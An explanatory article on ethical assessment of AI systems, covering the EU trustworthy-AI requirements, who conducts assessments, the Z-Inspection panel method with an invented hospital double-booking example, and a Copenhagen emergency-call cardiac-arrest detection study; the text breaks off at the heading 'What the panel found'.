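# Structured ethical assessment of AI systems before deployment

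## What an ethical assessment before deployment is

An ethical assessment of an AI system is a structured examination of whether an organisation ought to use the system, for what purpose and under what conditions. When the assessment takes place before deployment, the organisation has answers before the system affects any real patient, job applicant or citizen. Some organisations bring in a panel of doctors, computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists and other specialists, who work through scenarios of how people would use the system. Others fill in a questionnaire themselves. The operator is the organisation that develops, buys or runs the system and is responsible for its use. The usual term in panel reports is "use-case owner", and the EU law term for an organisation that uses a system is "deployer".

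Assessors examine the socio-technical system, meaning the AI together with the people, institutions, rules and equipment around it, because a prediction has no effect until a nurse reads it or a booking clerk acts on it.

### Beyond accuracy and legality

Suppose patients miss a fifth of the appointments at a hospital's outpatient clinics, and a vendor offers software that predicts, from past attendance and home address, who will miss their next one. The clinics would book a second patient into every slot the software flags. The software does well in an accuracy test against last year's attendance, and a legal check of data protection, discrimination law and the vendor's contract finds no problems. Nobody has yet asked who the flagged patients are. If many of them live at the far end of a poor bus line, the software is right that they miss appointments, but when they do make the journey,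 they will share their slot with another patient and wait longest. In an ethical assessment, assessors ask whether that is acceptable, who would notice it and where a patient could complain. They also ask whether the hospital needs a prediction at all, since a phone call the day before, or an appointment that fits the bus timetable, might fill the same slots.

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of research on AI audits, classifies them by the standard they apply. Technical audits measure a system against specifications for accuracy, robustness or safety, and legal audits measure it against regulations. Ethics-based audits use voluntary principles and deal with what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with the law. Mökander also takes two questions from earlier work: did we build the system right, and did we build the right system?

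Two of the review's cases show the difference. In one, a well-qualified woman could not find work because a data-scraping program had confused her with someone who had the same name and postcode, and a vetting algorithm used by many recruiters passed on that person's alleged offence. Everyone involved, including the employers, would have benefited from a correct record, so better engineering could have solved the problem. The other case is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that collected billions of images from social media without users' consent. Mökander finds it unclear whether the company broke the law, but evident that it violated citizens' expectations. More accurate facial recognition would not have resolved that objection and might have made it more serious.

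Technical, legal and ethical standards overlap in practice. A system that fails technically or breaks the law will rarely be judged ethical, and auditors need technical tests to find out whether a system treats groups differently. An ethical assessment therefore adds to the technical and legal checks but cannot replace them.

The question of whether to use AI at all receives its fullest treatment in health care. Guidance from the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU (2022), warns of "technological solutionism", the hope that a technology will remove problems whose causes are social, economic or institutional. It goes on to give several grounds for leaving a tool out:

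- The tool may not meet the scientific standards that apply to other medical technology. ITU points to digital tools from the early COVID-19 pandemic, and holds that an emergency does not justify deploying unproven ones.
- The place where it would run may lack the data, the infrastructure or the regulators that it presupposes.
- It may work and still do harm. Software that accurately predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes or HIV infection could help those people, and could also stigmatise them, expose them to aggressive drug marketing or lead doctors to over-treat people who are healthy.
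- Its benefits may not justify what it costs to buy the tool and train the staff.
- It may not fit the people it is meant for, for instance because nobody paid for translation.

ITU also sees a risk in not deploying a tool. The public expects machines to be perfect but forgives human mistakes, and doctors may overrate their own skill at a task. Where evidence shows that a tool has a measurable benefit, people can die because it isn't used, and the decision to refuse it may deserve blame. The right decision also varies by country. A tool that a rich country rightly turns down might suit a country with too few health workers, provided that patients who receive a diagnosis can also get treatment.

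### The European framework and its seven requirements

Assessors need a standard to judge a system against, and in Europe they have mostly used the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are not binding, but they later influenced the EU's AI Act.

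They set three conditions. Trustworthy AI is lawful, meaning that it respects all applicable laws and regulations. It is ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values. And it is robust, both technically and in its social environment. Beneath the conditions lie four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which is the group's word for openness about what a system does and why. From these the group derived seven requirements for practical use:

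1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system and step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls access to it.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, what its limits are and how it reached a result.
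5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias, people with disabilities can use it, and those it affects have a say.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits society, including future generations, and spares the environment.
7. Accountability: somebody answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

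The same group later turned the seven requirements into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), that operators can use to examine their own systems.

Part of the trouble with the list is that it is hard to object to anything on it. Mökander notes that different institutions' ethics documents vary in language but converge on a small set of principles. People who disagree about a particular system can usually still sign the same list. The invented hospital's managers and patients both want fairness, but they disagree about whether an extra forty minutes in the waiting room is unfair, and the fifth requirement includes no threshold for waiting times.

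The requirements also conflict with each other. To find out whether the booking software disadvantages immigrants, the hospital would have to record where its patients come from, which many of them would rather keep private. This is an ethical tension, a conflict between two values (here fairness and privacy) that arises when a particular system is put to a particular use. The list includes both values but no method for weighing them against each other, so somebody has to decide, and deciding well requires knowing a good deal about the clinic.

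The seven requirements, at least as the Commission summarises them, describe how an AI system should behave and how its operator should run it. A system could do fairly well on all of them and still be worse than a phone call.

The list still has uses. As Mökander points out, any audit needs a baseline fixed in advance, or the assessors can praise and blame as they please. A shared list also gives a cardiologist and a lawyer some common terms. The danger is treating a completed list as the result of the assessment. Mökander compares this to workplace safety audits, which can turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely.

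### Who asks, who supplies the evidence, who checks it

How much a finished assessment is worth to an outsider depends heavily on who carried it out. Three questions sort most cases.

| | Who asks the questions? | Who supplies the evidence? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The operator, often with a ready-made questionnaire | The operator | Nobody outside |
| Joint assessment | Outside experts together with the operator, at the operator's request | Mostly the operator | The outside experts, as far as the operator cooperates |
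| Independent assessment | People with no stake in the system | The operator and the assessors' own tests, with access that the operator does not control | The assessors, who also control their conclusions |

An operator may assess itself honestly and thoroughly, but nobody else can tell whether it has. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a paper on auditing machine-learning systems, describes a possible conflict of interest whenever a development team, or a colleague from another team in the same organisation, has to expose the product's weaknesses. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object more bluntly to companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a poor record in many other industries.

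Lawmakers still rely on self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reviewed 136 provisions on general-purpose AI, the kind that can serve many tasks, and found that ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Rules that provide for independent assessment tend to borrow it from financial supervision and data protection, which had outside examiners long before anyone called for them in AI.

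An outside evaluator is not necessarily independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever provides the means of testing. They must be able to run and repeat the tests, and they need institutional backing to keep assessing over time. The paper opens with a 2025 joint test of AI agents by national AI safety institutes, in which Kenya took part but did not have control. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and co-authored the report on the test. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The paper is about tests of AI models, but the same thing can happen on a hospital's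 panel, where an ethicist may write half the questions yet depend on the operator for every figure in the answers.

Full independence usually limits an assessor's access to information. *AI auditing* (2024) observes that auditors with no formal tie to their target struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation. Mökander reports a similar objection, that a company can refuse to hand over its data and models unless a law compels it. In a joint assessment, the operator opens its files because it asked for the assessment, but for the same reason it can withhold some of them.

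Assessments can rely on the operator's word to different degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The first level matches the best current practice, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. The scheme was not meant for a hospital buying booking software, but a reader of the hospital's assessment could fairly ask how high it would rank on a similar scale.

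Published work labels audits inconsistently, so the labels are unreliable. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca contracted an outside auditor to compare its use of AI with its own ethics principles. Mökander calls this an independent third-party audit, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which sets out the conventional terms, also counts ostensibly independent parties engaged to conduct an audit as third parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the organisation did not hire, so AstraZeneca's auditor would be "external". *AI auditing* classes anyone with a contract as internal. By the three questions in the table, AstraZeneca's audit is a joint assessment unless the company gave up control over both access and conclusions.

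The term "self-assessment" causes the most confusion because it has two meanings. In reports from Z-Inspection, a process in which a panel of outside experts examines a system through scenarios of its use, it means work that the panel did together with the operator. Elsewhere it means that an operator completed a questionnaire alone. The most important difference is whether anyone from outside looked at the evidence, and a reader cannot tell this from the term on the title page.

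### During design, just before use, or afterwards

The timing of an assessment determines what assessors can know and what they can still change. In co-design, assessors examine the system while it is being built and report their findings to the developers. Even the system's purpose can still change at that point. The invented hospital's vendor, for example, could drop double booking and build a reminder service instead. But the assessors lack evidence, because there is no finished product to test and nobody has worked with it.

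In an assessment just before use, assessors can examine a finished system and its test results. Their findings inform a decision to go ahead, hold back or attach conditions. They still have to guess how staff will behave. One common worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A test on stored records cannot show how strong that tendency will be on a busy ward.

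A post-hoc assessment examines a system already in use. Assessors can observe the system's actual effects, which gives them the best evidence of any kind of assessment, but by then the operator has paid for the system and reorganized work around it, and any harm has already begun. Several of the best-documented panel assessments are post-hoc, so they can show what a panel is able to find but not that its advice would have prevented a bad system from being deployed.

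A system that has been assessed early still needs to be assessed later. ITU wants health systems to keep evaluating a tool's effects throughout its real-world use. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or its users' habits can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

Some assessments also state a technology readiness level (TRL), a rating of a system's maturity from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a technology proven in operation).

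## How an expert panel assesses a system with scenarios

The best-documented way to assess an AI system with a panel is Z-Inspection. It grew out of a university project in which computer scientists tried to apply the EU expert group's guidelines to a real AI system. They could test the software, but they didn't know its field well enough to judge its use there and had trouble recognising the ethical issues in what they found, so they recruited people who could help. Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues (2021) set out the resulting process in *Z-Inspection®* and say that, to the best of their knowledge, it is the first for assessing trustworthy AI in practice. The Z-Inspection initiative, the network that runs it, now has more than 100 experts across 40 countries, according to *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, an article on the European Commission's Interoperable Europe portal.

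An assessment has three phases: set-up, assess and resolve. During set-up, the panel agrees on its members and on what it will examine. In the assess phase, it writes scenarios, checks the operator's claims and looks for problems. In the resolve phase, it advises the operator. The panel keeps a log throughout. In its first two years, the initiative assessed five systems this way, four of them in health care, at stages from early design to routine use.

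### Choosing the panel

Before the panel looks at the system, it establishes who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether anyone important is missing from the discussion. It also agrees with the operator on how to treat trade secrets. The operator may ask panel members to sign non-disclosure agreements or restrict what they can publish.

Panel members must have no conflict of interest, and the rule is strictest for vendors. If an outside company built the system, its staff stay off the panel, and the operator declares that it has no compromising ties to the company. In some assessments the operator also carried every message between the panel and the vendor. The initiative adopted these rules mainly after assessing a product already on sale, whose makers had a commercial interest in the outcome. The drawback is that the people who know the software best can answer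 questions only second-hand. Interoperable Europe reports that a panel in the Dutch province of Friesland, which assessed a prototype for monitoring nature reserves, kept the company that had built it out of the working groups but interviewed it.

When an operator develops its own system, the people who built it may also help assess it. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) assessed an early version of a tool that explains a person's genetic risk of diabetes, and two of the researchers who had created the tool sat in the medical working group. That may be sensible in co-design, where the aim is to improve the tool, but it makes the group's findings less independent than a reader might assume.

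The initiative found that panels of 10 to 20 experts were the most efficient. A smaller panel will probably lack expertise in some field, and a larger one spends too much time on coordination (one panel had more than 40 members). The initiative's model panel has fifteen people: a leader, a rapporteur who takes the minutes and organises the documents, two people from the operator, three experts in the field where the system will work, three technical experts, one representative of the end users, two ethicists and two lawyers. Several specialists from one field are useful because they may want different things from the same tool, as a general practitioner and a dermatologist might. Once the panel is complete, the leader should add people only to fill a gap in its expertise, since newcomers can upset the balance.

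The model panel has no one representing patients, although the initiative lists representatives of affected people among the roles a panel needs. The initiative concedes that it needs to experiment more with how to involve them.

The panel also decides what the assessment will cover. For the invented hospital with its double-booking software, it might include the reminder letters and the bus timetable but leave out billing. A narrow scope keeps the work manageable, but the initiative advises making the scope as wide as is feasible so that the assessment takes in more people's concerns.

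### Writing a scenario

The socio-technical scenario is a written account of how people use, or would use, the system, detailed enough for a doctor, a programmer and a lawyer each to find problems with it. The panel usually builds it over several workshops, in which the operator presents the system and answers questions. Members then read a written summary and add further questions. *To explain or not to explain?* describes four such workshops, held online, on software already in use for detecting cardiac arrest in emergency calls. They had 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants, including the people who had initiated the technology.

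The template that Beuthan and colleagues used has eleven headings. Seven concern the system and its use: aim, actors, expectations, worries, context, interaction and technology. The other four are field tests, intellectual property, the legal framework and any earlier ethical approval. For the hospital, a short version of the scenario might look like this:

- Aim: to fill the slots that patients leave empty, about one in five.
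- Primary actors: the booking clerks, who use the software directly.
- Secondary actors: the patients and the clinic doctors, who never see the software but have to live with its bookings.
- Tertiary actors: relatives who drive patients in, and family doctors who refer them.
- Expectations and worries: managers expect shorter waiting lists, and doctors dread the morning when everyone turns up.
- Workflow: the software flags patients overnight, and a clerk books a second patient into each flagged slot. If both come, whoever registers first goes in first. If a patient goes home unseen, the clerk records a missed appointment, because the form has no other option.
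- Technology: a statistical model that the vendor retrains every year on the hospital's attendance records.
- Setting: a public hospital that cannot afford more clinic hours. The bus from the outlying villages arrives at ten past the hour.

The experts can follow one patient through the scenario. A woman from one of the villages has missed two appointments, so the software flags her. She comes anyway, ten minutes late because of the bus, and finds that another patient has registered before her. After waiting an hour, she has to leave to catch the bus home. The clerk records a missed appointment, and next year's version of the software, trained on that record, rates her as even less likely to come. The software's measured accuracy goes up because it predicted an absence and the records show one. Testing it against those records cannot reveal the fault, because they wrongly count her as absent.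 To find it, the panel needs someone who knows the bus timetable and someone who knows the form the clerk fills in.

### Where the scenarios come from

The initiative credits its use of scenarios to work by Leikas and colleagues (2019) on designing autonomous systems, and to the ethicist Federica Lucivero's book *Ethical Assessments of Emerging Technologies* (2016). Lucivero's book addresses the difficulty of assessing a technology early, when often only promises about it exist. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) had already warned ethicists not to take such promises for granted, and proposed examining separately whether the technology is feasible, whether society would find it usable and whether it is desirable.

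This draws on a series of Dutch studies of how technology and morality change each other. Swierstra, Boenink and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality*, observe that most forecasting tools deal with "hard" impacts, the measurable effects on health, safety and the environment. "Soft" impacts, on people's roles, responsibilities, norms and identities, get much less attention. Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts*, attributes this neglect to policymakers and technology companies, who accept responsibility for harm that is measurable, uncontroversial and directly caused by the technology. They tend to dismiss impacts that fail any of these conditions as too vague, and nobody answers for them. The village patient's wasted morning is a mixed case. The hospital could easily measure it, but people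 might dispute whether it counts as harm, and the bus company partly caused it.

The same authors argue that a technology can change the moral standards by which people judge it. Swierstra gives the example of the contraceptive pill, which looked extremely suspect by the sexual morality of the 1950s and helped to unsettle that morality. Something similar could happen in the hospital on a much smaller scale. Once patients learn that the clinic books two people into the same appointment slot, they may no longer think it inconsiderate to stay away without cancelling.

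Scenarios of this older kind are used to imagine such changes and the disputes that come with them. In a project description, 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, criticizes earlier scenarios for relying on technologists' assessments, leaving out controversy and assuming that technology does not change moral beliefs. *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*, by Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink, applies the approach to medicine with a scenario about screening people for genetic susceptibility to common diseases.

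Z-Inspection still focuses on people and setting but deals much less with moral change. The template covers conflicts between the actors and possible future uses, but none of its eleven headings covers how the system might change what people consider acceptable. The panel would therefore raise the point about cancelling only if a member happened to think of it.

### Checking claims against evidence

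The initiative noticed that operators tended to control how their system's effects on people were described, even when they had little experience of such effects. Its panels therefore keep the operator's statements separate from their own, and ask the operator for precise claims that evidence could support or refute.

The initiative organises these using a framework called claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a definite statement about the system. The evidence might be a test result or a document, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Experts break a large claim into smaller ones until each is simple enough to check.

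Suppose the vendor claims that the booking software is 88% accurate and submits a test on 1,000 past appointments. Patients missed 200 of those appointments, so a program that flagged nobody would have been 80% accurate. The panel asks for the full results and learns that the software flagged 160 appointments, of which patients missed 120 and kept 40. A quarter of the flagged patients would have turned up to find someone else in their slot. The test supports the claim about accuracy, but not the further claim that double booking will inconvenience hardly anyone.

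The panel also has to establish what the operator means by vague words such as "fair" before it can ask for evidence. A manager who calls the bookings fair may mean that the software ignores ethnicity, while a patient may mean that everyone waits about equally long.

Sometimes the experts disagree about the evidence, and each side can cite peer-reviewed studies. The initiative advises recording both views. During the co-design of a tool for assessing skin lesions, one such disagreement led the operator to rethink the tool's main goal.

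### From plain words to the seven requirements

In the earliest assessments, one mixed team looked for ethical problems. As panels grew, the initiative divided them into working groups of people with similar backgrounds. Beuthan and colleagues had one group for ethics, law and human rights, one for health care and one for AI technology. The groups first work separately so that they don't bias each other. They then exchange draft reports, comment on them and write final versions.

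Up to this point everyone describes problems in their own words. Next comes mapping, in which each group assigns its problems to one or more of the seven requirements. At the hospital the result might be:

| Working group | Problem in the group's own words | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic staff | People who give up and go home count as no-shows | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
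| Technical experts | Some of the training data is wrong, and the software's own bookings add to the errors | Privacy and data governance |
| Lawyers and ethicists | Patients cannot correct a record that gets them worse service | Accountability |

The initiative also tried mapping problems to the four ethical principles behind the requirements, but these were too coarse. It then tried the finer subdivisions of the requirements, which gave people too many options. A panel can use a different list, such as UNESCO's or the OECD's principles for AI.

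Members from every group then combine the results into one list that they must all agree on. The three entries in the table describe the same problem, so the hospital's panel would merge them. People can do this by hand when there are fewer than about ten problems. The panel that assessed chest X-ray software had more than fifty, which its groups had mapped very differently, and it needed language-processing software to help find the overlaps.

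Experts may map the same problem to different requirements. The initiative considers this a strength because the differences reveal several sides of the problem. That seems right for discussion, but it also means that counting the problems under each requirement has little value, since the totals would depend on who is on the panel as well as on the system's faults.

### Tensions, and what each kind implies

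A programmer may spot a technical fault without seeing the conflict of values behind it. Panels therefore use a catalogue of typical tensions from Jess Whittlestone and other researchers. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) use "tension" for fundamental conflicts of values and for those that are only apparent. They criticise lists of principles for merely postponing the debate about such conflicts.

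The catalogue itself is in a longer report, the Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* (2019). It has eight entries:

- Accuracy versus fairness: the algorithm that is most accurate on average may discriminate against a minority.
- Accuracy versus explainability: the most accurate algorithms may be too complex for their users, or even their developers, to understand.
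- Privacy versus transparency: respect for personal data or trade secrets may rule out a full account of how an algorithm works.
- Quality of services versus privacy: a public service can fit people better if it knows more about them.
- Personalisation versus solidarity: individually tailored services may weaken people's willingness to provide for each other.
- Convenience versus dignity: automation saves effort but may erode skills and values that nobody can quantify.
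- Satisfaction of preferences versus equality: AI may create new industries and also deepen poverty and exclusion.
- Efficiency versus safety and sustainability: rapid progress may leave too little time to make systems safe.

No such list can be complete, and the report adds three contrasts that help people find other tensions: winners versus losers, short term versus long term, and local versus global. The hospital's problem fits the contrast between winners and losers better than any of the eight entries, because some patients get an earlier appointment while those who come by bus are worse off.

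A panel's advice depends on how deep the conflict between values is. In a true dilemma, the values conflict by nature and no practical solution can reconcile them. The report's example is Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. In a dilemma like this, a Z-Inspection panel advises the operator to acknowledge the dilemma and state openly which value it is putting first and why.

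A dilemma in practice arises from the current limits of technology, time or money. The panel then often gives technical advice, such as to collect more data, validate the model further or give users a better way to report faults. The Nuffield Foundation report points out that the operator can also choose between using the system now and accepting a trade-off, or waiting and paying for research that might remove the conflict.

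In a false dilemma, one option serves both values, and the panel recommends it. The hospital's managers might believe they have to choose between empty slots and patients who wait an hour. But a clerk could phone the flagged patients the day before and give away only the slots of those who say they aren't coming.

The last two kinds overlap. The report lists waiting for better technology both as a way out of a false dilemma and as one of the choices in a dilemma in practice. If the hospital has nobody to make the phone calls this year, its false dilemma becomes a dilemma in practice, even though the software and the patients are the same. The label therefore depends on how much time and money the panel thinks the operator could find. The panel chooses the label by consensus, and an operator short of money would probably prefer the one that requires less of it.

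True dilemmas also raise the question of who should choose. Cost-benefit analysis can inform the decision, but the report warns against leaving the decision to it because it may hide controversial judgements behind numbers. The report favours public deliberation, in which experts and moderators guide small groups of citizens through the controversy. A Z-Inspection panel asks for less, since the operator has to explain its choice but can still make it alone.

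### Recommendations and later checks

In the resolve phase, the panel turns its list into advice on appropriate use, on reducing risks and on redress for people whom the system harms. The hospital's panel might recommend four things:

1. Add "left before being seen" to the attendance form, and keep those visits out of the training data.
2. Phone flagged patients the day before, and rebook a slot only when the patient cancels.
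3. Offer patients from the villages appointments at half past the hour.
4. Compare the waiting times of flagged and unflagged patients every three months, and stop double booking if the gap grows.

The last item is part of what the initiative calls ethical maintenance, which means continuing to monitor a system after its assessment. The initiative wants operators to watch for changes to the model and its use, and also for advances in medical knowledge, which can change what counts as a correct answer.

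The hospital does not have to follow any of this advice. The initiative describes how to get operators to act on at least some of it as "an open area of practical research".

### The limits of the method

Z-Inspection assessments are voluntary and non-binding. They rely heavily on the operator's cooperation and good faith, since the operator requests the assessment, supplies the information and decides what to do with the results. Mökander cites Michael Power's study of financial auditing, *The Audit Society*, on a long-standing tension in audits, which require auditors to be independent but work best when both sides cooperate.

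Descriptions of the method do not always make clear that the assessments are joint. *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Zicari, Amann and colleagues, 2022) refers to a series of joint assessments in health care as "independent assessments".

The experts volunteer or take part as researchers, and they accept no money from the operator. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it limits the time they can give, and some contribute much more than others. Past panels have gone without code reviews, security reviews and red teaming, in which experts attack a system to expose its weaknesses, because they lacked qualified people. Such a panel can notice that a claim has no evidence behind it, but it is much less likely to find a programming error that the operator doesn't know about.

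Past panels also lacked specialists in human behaviour, human-machine interaction and user interface design. This is a weakness because the method is largely about how people will use a system. For example, predicting whether clerks will overrule the booking software when they know that a patient is coming requires an understanding of automation bias, in which neither cardiologists nor machine-learning experts have special training.

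The Z-Inspection initiative compared its method with several other procedures, including capAI, by Floridi and colleagues, and judged its own the least rigid. Z-Inspection has no list of common pitfalls or required evidence, so a panel needs people who have used the method before. However, the panel can follow up whatever matters in a particular case, such as a bus timetable, and experts can contribute without much prior knowledge of AI or ethics. The initiative considers capAI better suited to checking legal compliance and likens its own work to scientific peer review. A fixed procedure also lets an outsider see which steps the assessors skipped, whereas two panels using Z-Inspection could look into different aspects of the same booking software without breaking any rules.

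Most published evaluations of the method come from its developers. They revised it using internal reviews, suggestions from participants and interviews with outside stakeholders of past assessments. They report only changes that proved useful in at least one further assessment, which is a reasonable rule, but they judged the usefulness themselves.

Outsiders have mostly described the method without testing it. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a research review, summarises the three phases. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) recommends the method as preparation for the EU's AI Act and reports that such assessments help to identify ethical risks and improve design, but it does not compare the method with another. The OECD's *Z-Inspection®* entry, in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists four uses of the method, with a disclaimer that the OECD does not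 vet or endorse the tools it lists.

Interoperable Europe provides the most informative outside account, although it relies on interviews with the initiative's founder and two Dutch officials involved in the Friesland assessment. The main difficulties it reports are that the method is hard to scale to large numbers of systems and that the outcome can depend on who sits on the panel. The initiative plans a faster version and guidance on when the full process is worth the effort, but neither would show how much the outcome depends on the panel. Measuring that would require two panels to assess the same system independently and then compare their lists, and nobody appears to have published such a trial.

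## Cardiac-arrest alerts on emergency calls in Copenhagen

When a person's heart stops outside a hospital, someone else has to call for help, often a husband or wife who doesn't understand what has happened. The dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description. If they recognise it, they can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep blood moving, until the ambulance arrives. Every minute without CPR cuts the chance of survival by about 10%, and after 15 minutes almost nobody survives.

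Dispatchers in Copenhagen were missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests. They are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training, but only about one call in a hundred concerns a cardiac arrest, so each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handles 10 to 20 a year. Some patients also gasp for a while after their heart stops, and callers mistake this for breathing.

In 2016 the emergency service began working on the problem with Corti, a new Danish company whose software looked for patterns in phone calls. Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a set of slides from the service, illustrates what the partners hoped for. In the example, a relative is unsure whether the patient is breathing, then mentions gasping that sounds like snoring. Two seconds later an alert puts the probability of cardiac arrest at over 90% and suggests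 chest compressions.

The service put the system into routine use in autumn 2020. A Z-Inspection panel assessed it while it was in use, so the assessment was post-hoc. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues published the findings in July 2021 in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. The assessment was also a joint one, although the abstract refers to an "independent team". Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, who led the project at the emergency service, presented the system to the panel, and he and his colleague Helle Collatz Christensen co-wrote the panel's report.

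### From speech to an alert

The software processes calls to the 112 emergency line as they happen. A neural network turns the sound into text. Ready-made products couldn't handle poor sound and callers who shout or cry, and in 2018 there was no Danish language model to build on, so the service commissioned its own system from Corti. It supplied recordings of its calls from 2014 as training data. A second model, the classifier, uses the text to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. It updates the estimate every second, based on everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. When the probability passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

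Blomberg's team told the panel that the estimated probability of cardiac arrest rises if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, and rises again if the caller mentions blue lips. The two signs together set off the alert.

An earlier version of the model also used background sounds, because gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest. But passing buses and chairs scraping across the floor sounded similar and caused many false alerts, so the developers restricted the model to words.

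The dispatcher's screen changes only when the system predicts a cardiac arrest. These alerts are not fully independent of the dispatcher's judgement, because the model analyses both sides of the conversation. A dispatcher who already suspects a cardiac arrest will ask about breathing and consciousness, and those questions and their answers can raise the model's estimated probability of an arrest.

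### The test on old recordings

*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) compared the software with the dispatchers on 108,607 calls from 2014, including 918 arrests confirmed by the national cardiac arrest registry. The researchers left out arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew and those where somebody had started CPR before calling, because the dispatcher did not need to recognise them. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reported a later trial of the same software on live calls.

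Both studies use three measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cardiac arrests that the software (or the dispatcher) recognises.
- Specificity is the share of all other calls that it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that turn out to be right.

| | Software, 2014 calls | Dispatchers, 2014 calls | Software, trial | Dispatchers, trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
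| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.4% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software's figures barely changed between old recordings and live calls, which is unusual and a point in its favor. The dispatchers' positive predictive value rose a lot, perhaps partly because of how the researchers counted the dispatchers' false suspicions. In the 2014 data, they identified these by searching written logs for words such as "lifeless".

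The software was also faster on the old recordings, with a median time to recognition of 44 seconds against 54 for the dispatchers. In some calls it was minutes ahead. However, as Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge, its 84.1% sensitivity is based on its verdict at the end of each recording, too late for a dispatcher to use. By then, the recording might also include the dispatcher's CPR instructions, which would make the arrest rather easy to recognise.

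Early publicity was more favorable. The trade outlet HTN reported in 2018 that the software detected 93.1% of arrests and was 31 seconds faster than dispatchers.

### Why a sensitive alarm is mostly wrong

It may seem odd that software with a specificity of 97.3% is wrong in about four out of five of its alerts. The reason is that cardiac arrests are so rare, and the 2014 figures are enough to work it out:

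- Of the 918 calls about a cardiac arrest, the software recognised 772.
- The other 107,689 calls were about something else. The software gave a false alert on 2.7% of them, which is about 2,908 calls.
- That makes 772 + 2,908 = 3,680 alerts, and 772 ÷ 3,680 is 21%.

There were 117 other calls for every cardiac arrest, so even a small error rate on those calls produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If half of all calls had been about cardiac arrests, about 97% of the same software's alerts would have been correct. At the actual rate, it would need a specificity of about 99.3% for just half of its alerts to be correct.

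Zicari and colleagues note that fewer than one in five alerts in the trial were correct, and warn that "such low sensitivity" might lead dispatchers to ignore true alerts. The correct term is low positive predictive value. The software's sensitivity was high, and lowering the alert threshold to raise it further would produce even more false alerts.

### The randomised trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The service received 226,130 calls, but the software processed only three quarters of them because the servers were too small. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these. In about half, the alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen, and in the rest the computer only recorded it. After the researchers removed false alerts and other unsuitable calls, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

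Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when the alert appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared on calls where it was not shown.

The trial was poorly suited to detecting a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points. But it included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without an alert, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The alerts clearly did not make a large difference to the dispatchers'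 work, but they may have helped a little.

The trial did not measure survival, so it is unknown whether the alerts saved anyone. The researchers told the panel that measuring survival would have required several emergency centres or about eight years.

The last call entered the trial on 31 December 2019. The service put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial results were published in January 2021. Neither the trial article nor the panel's report explains why the service went ahead with a tool that had not improved recognition in its own trial.

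### What the panel found

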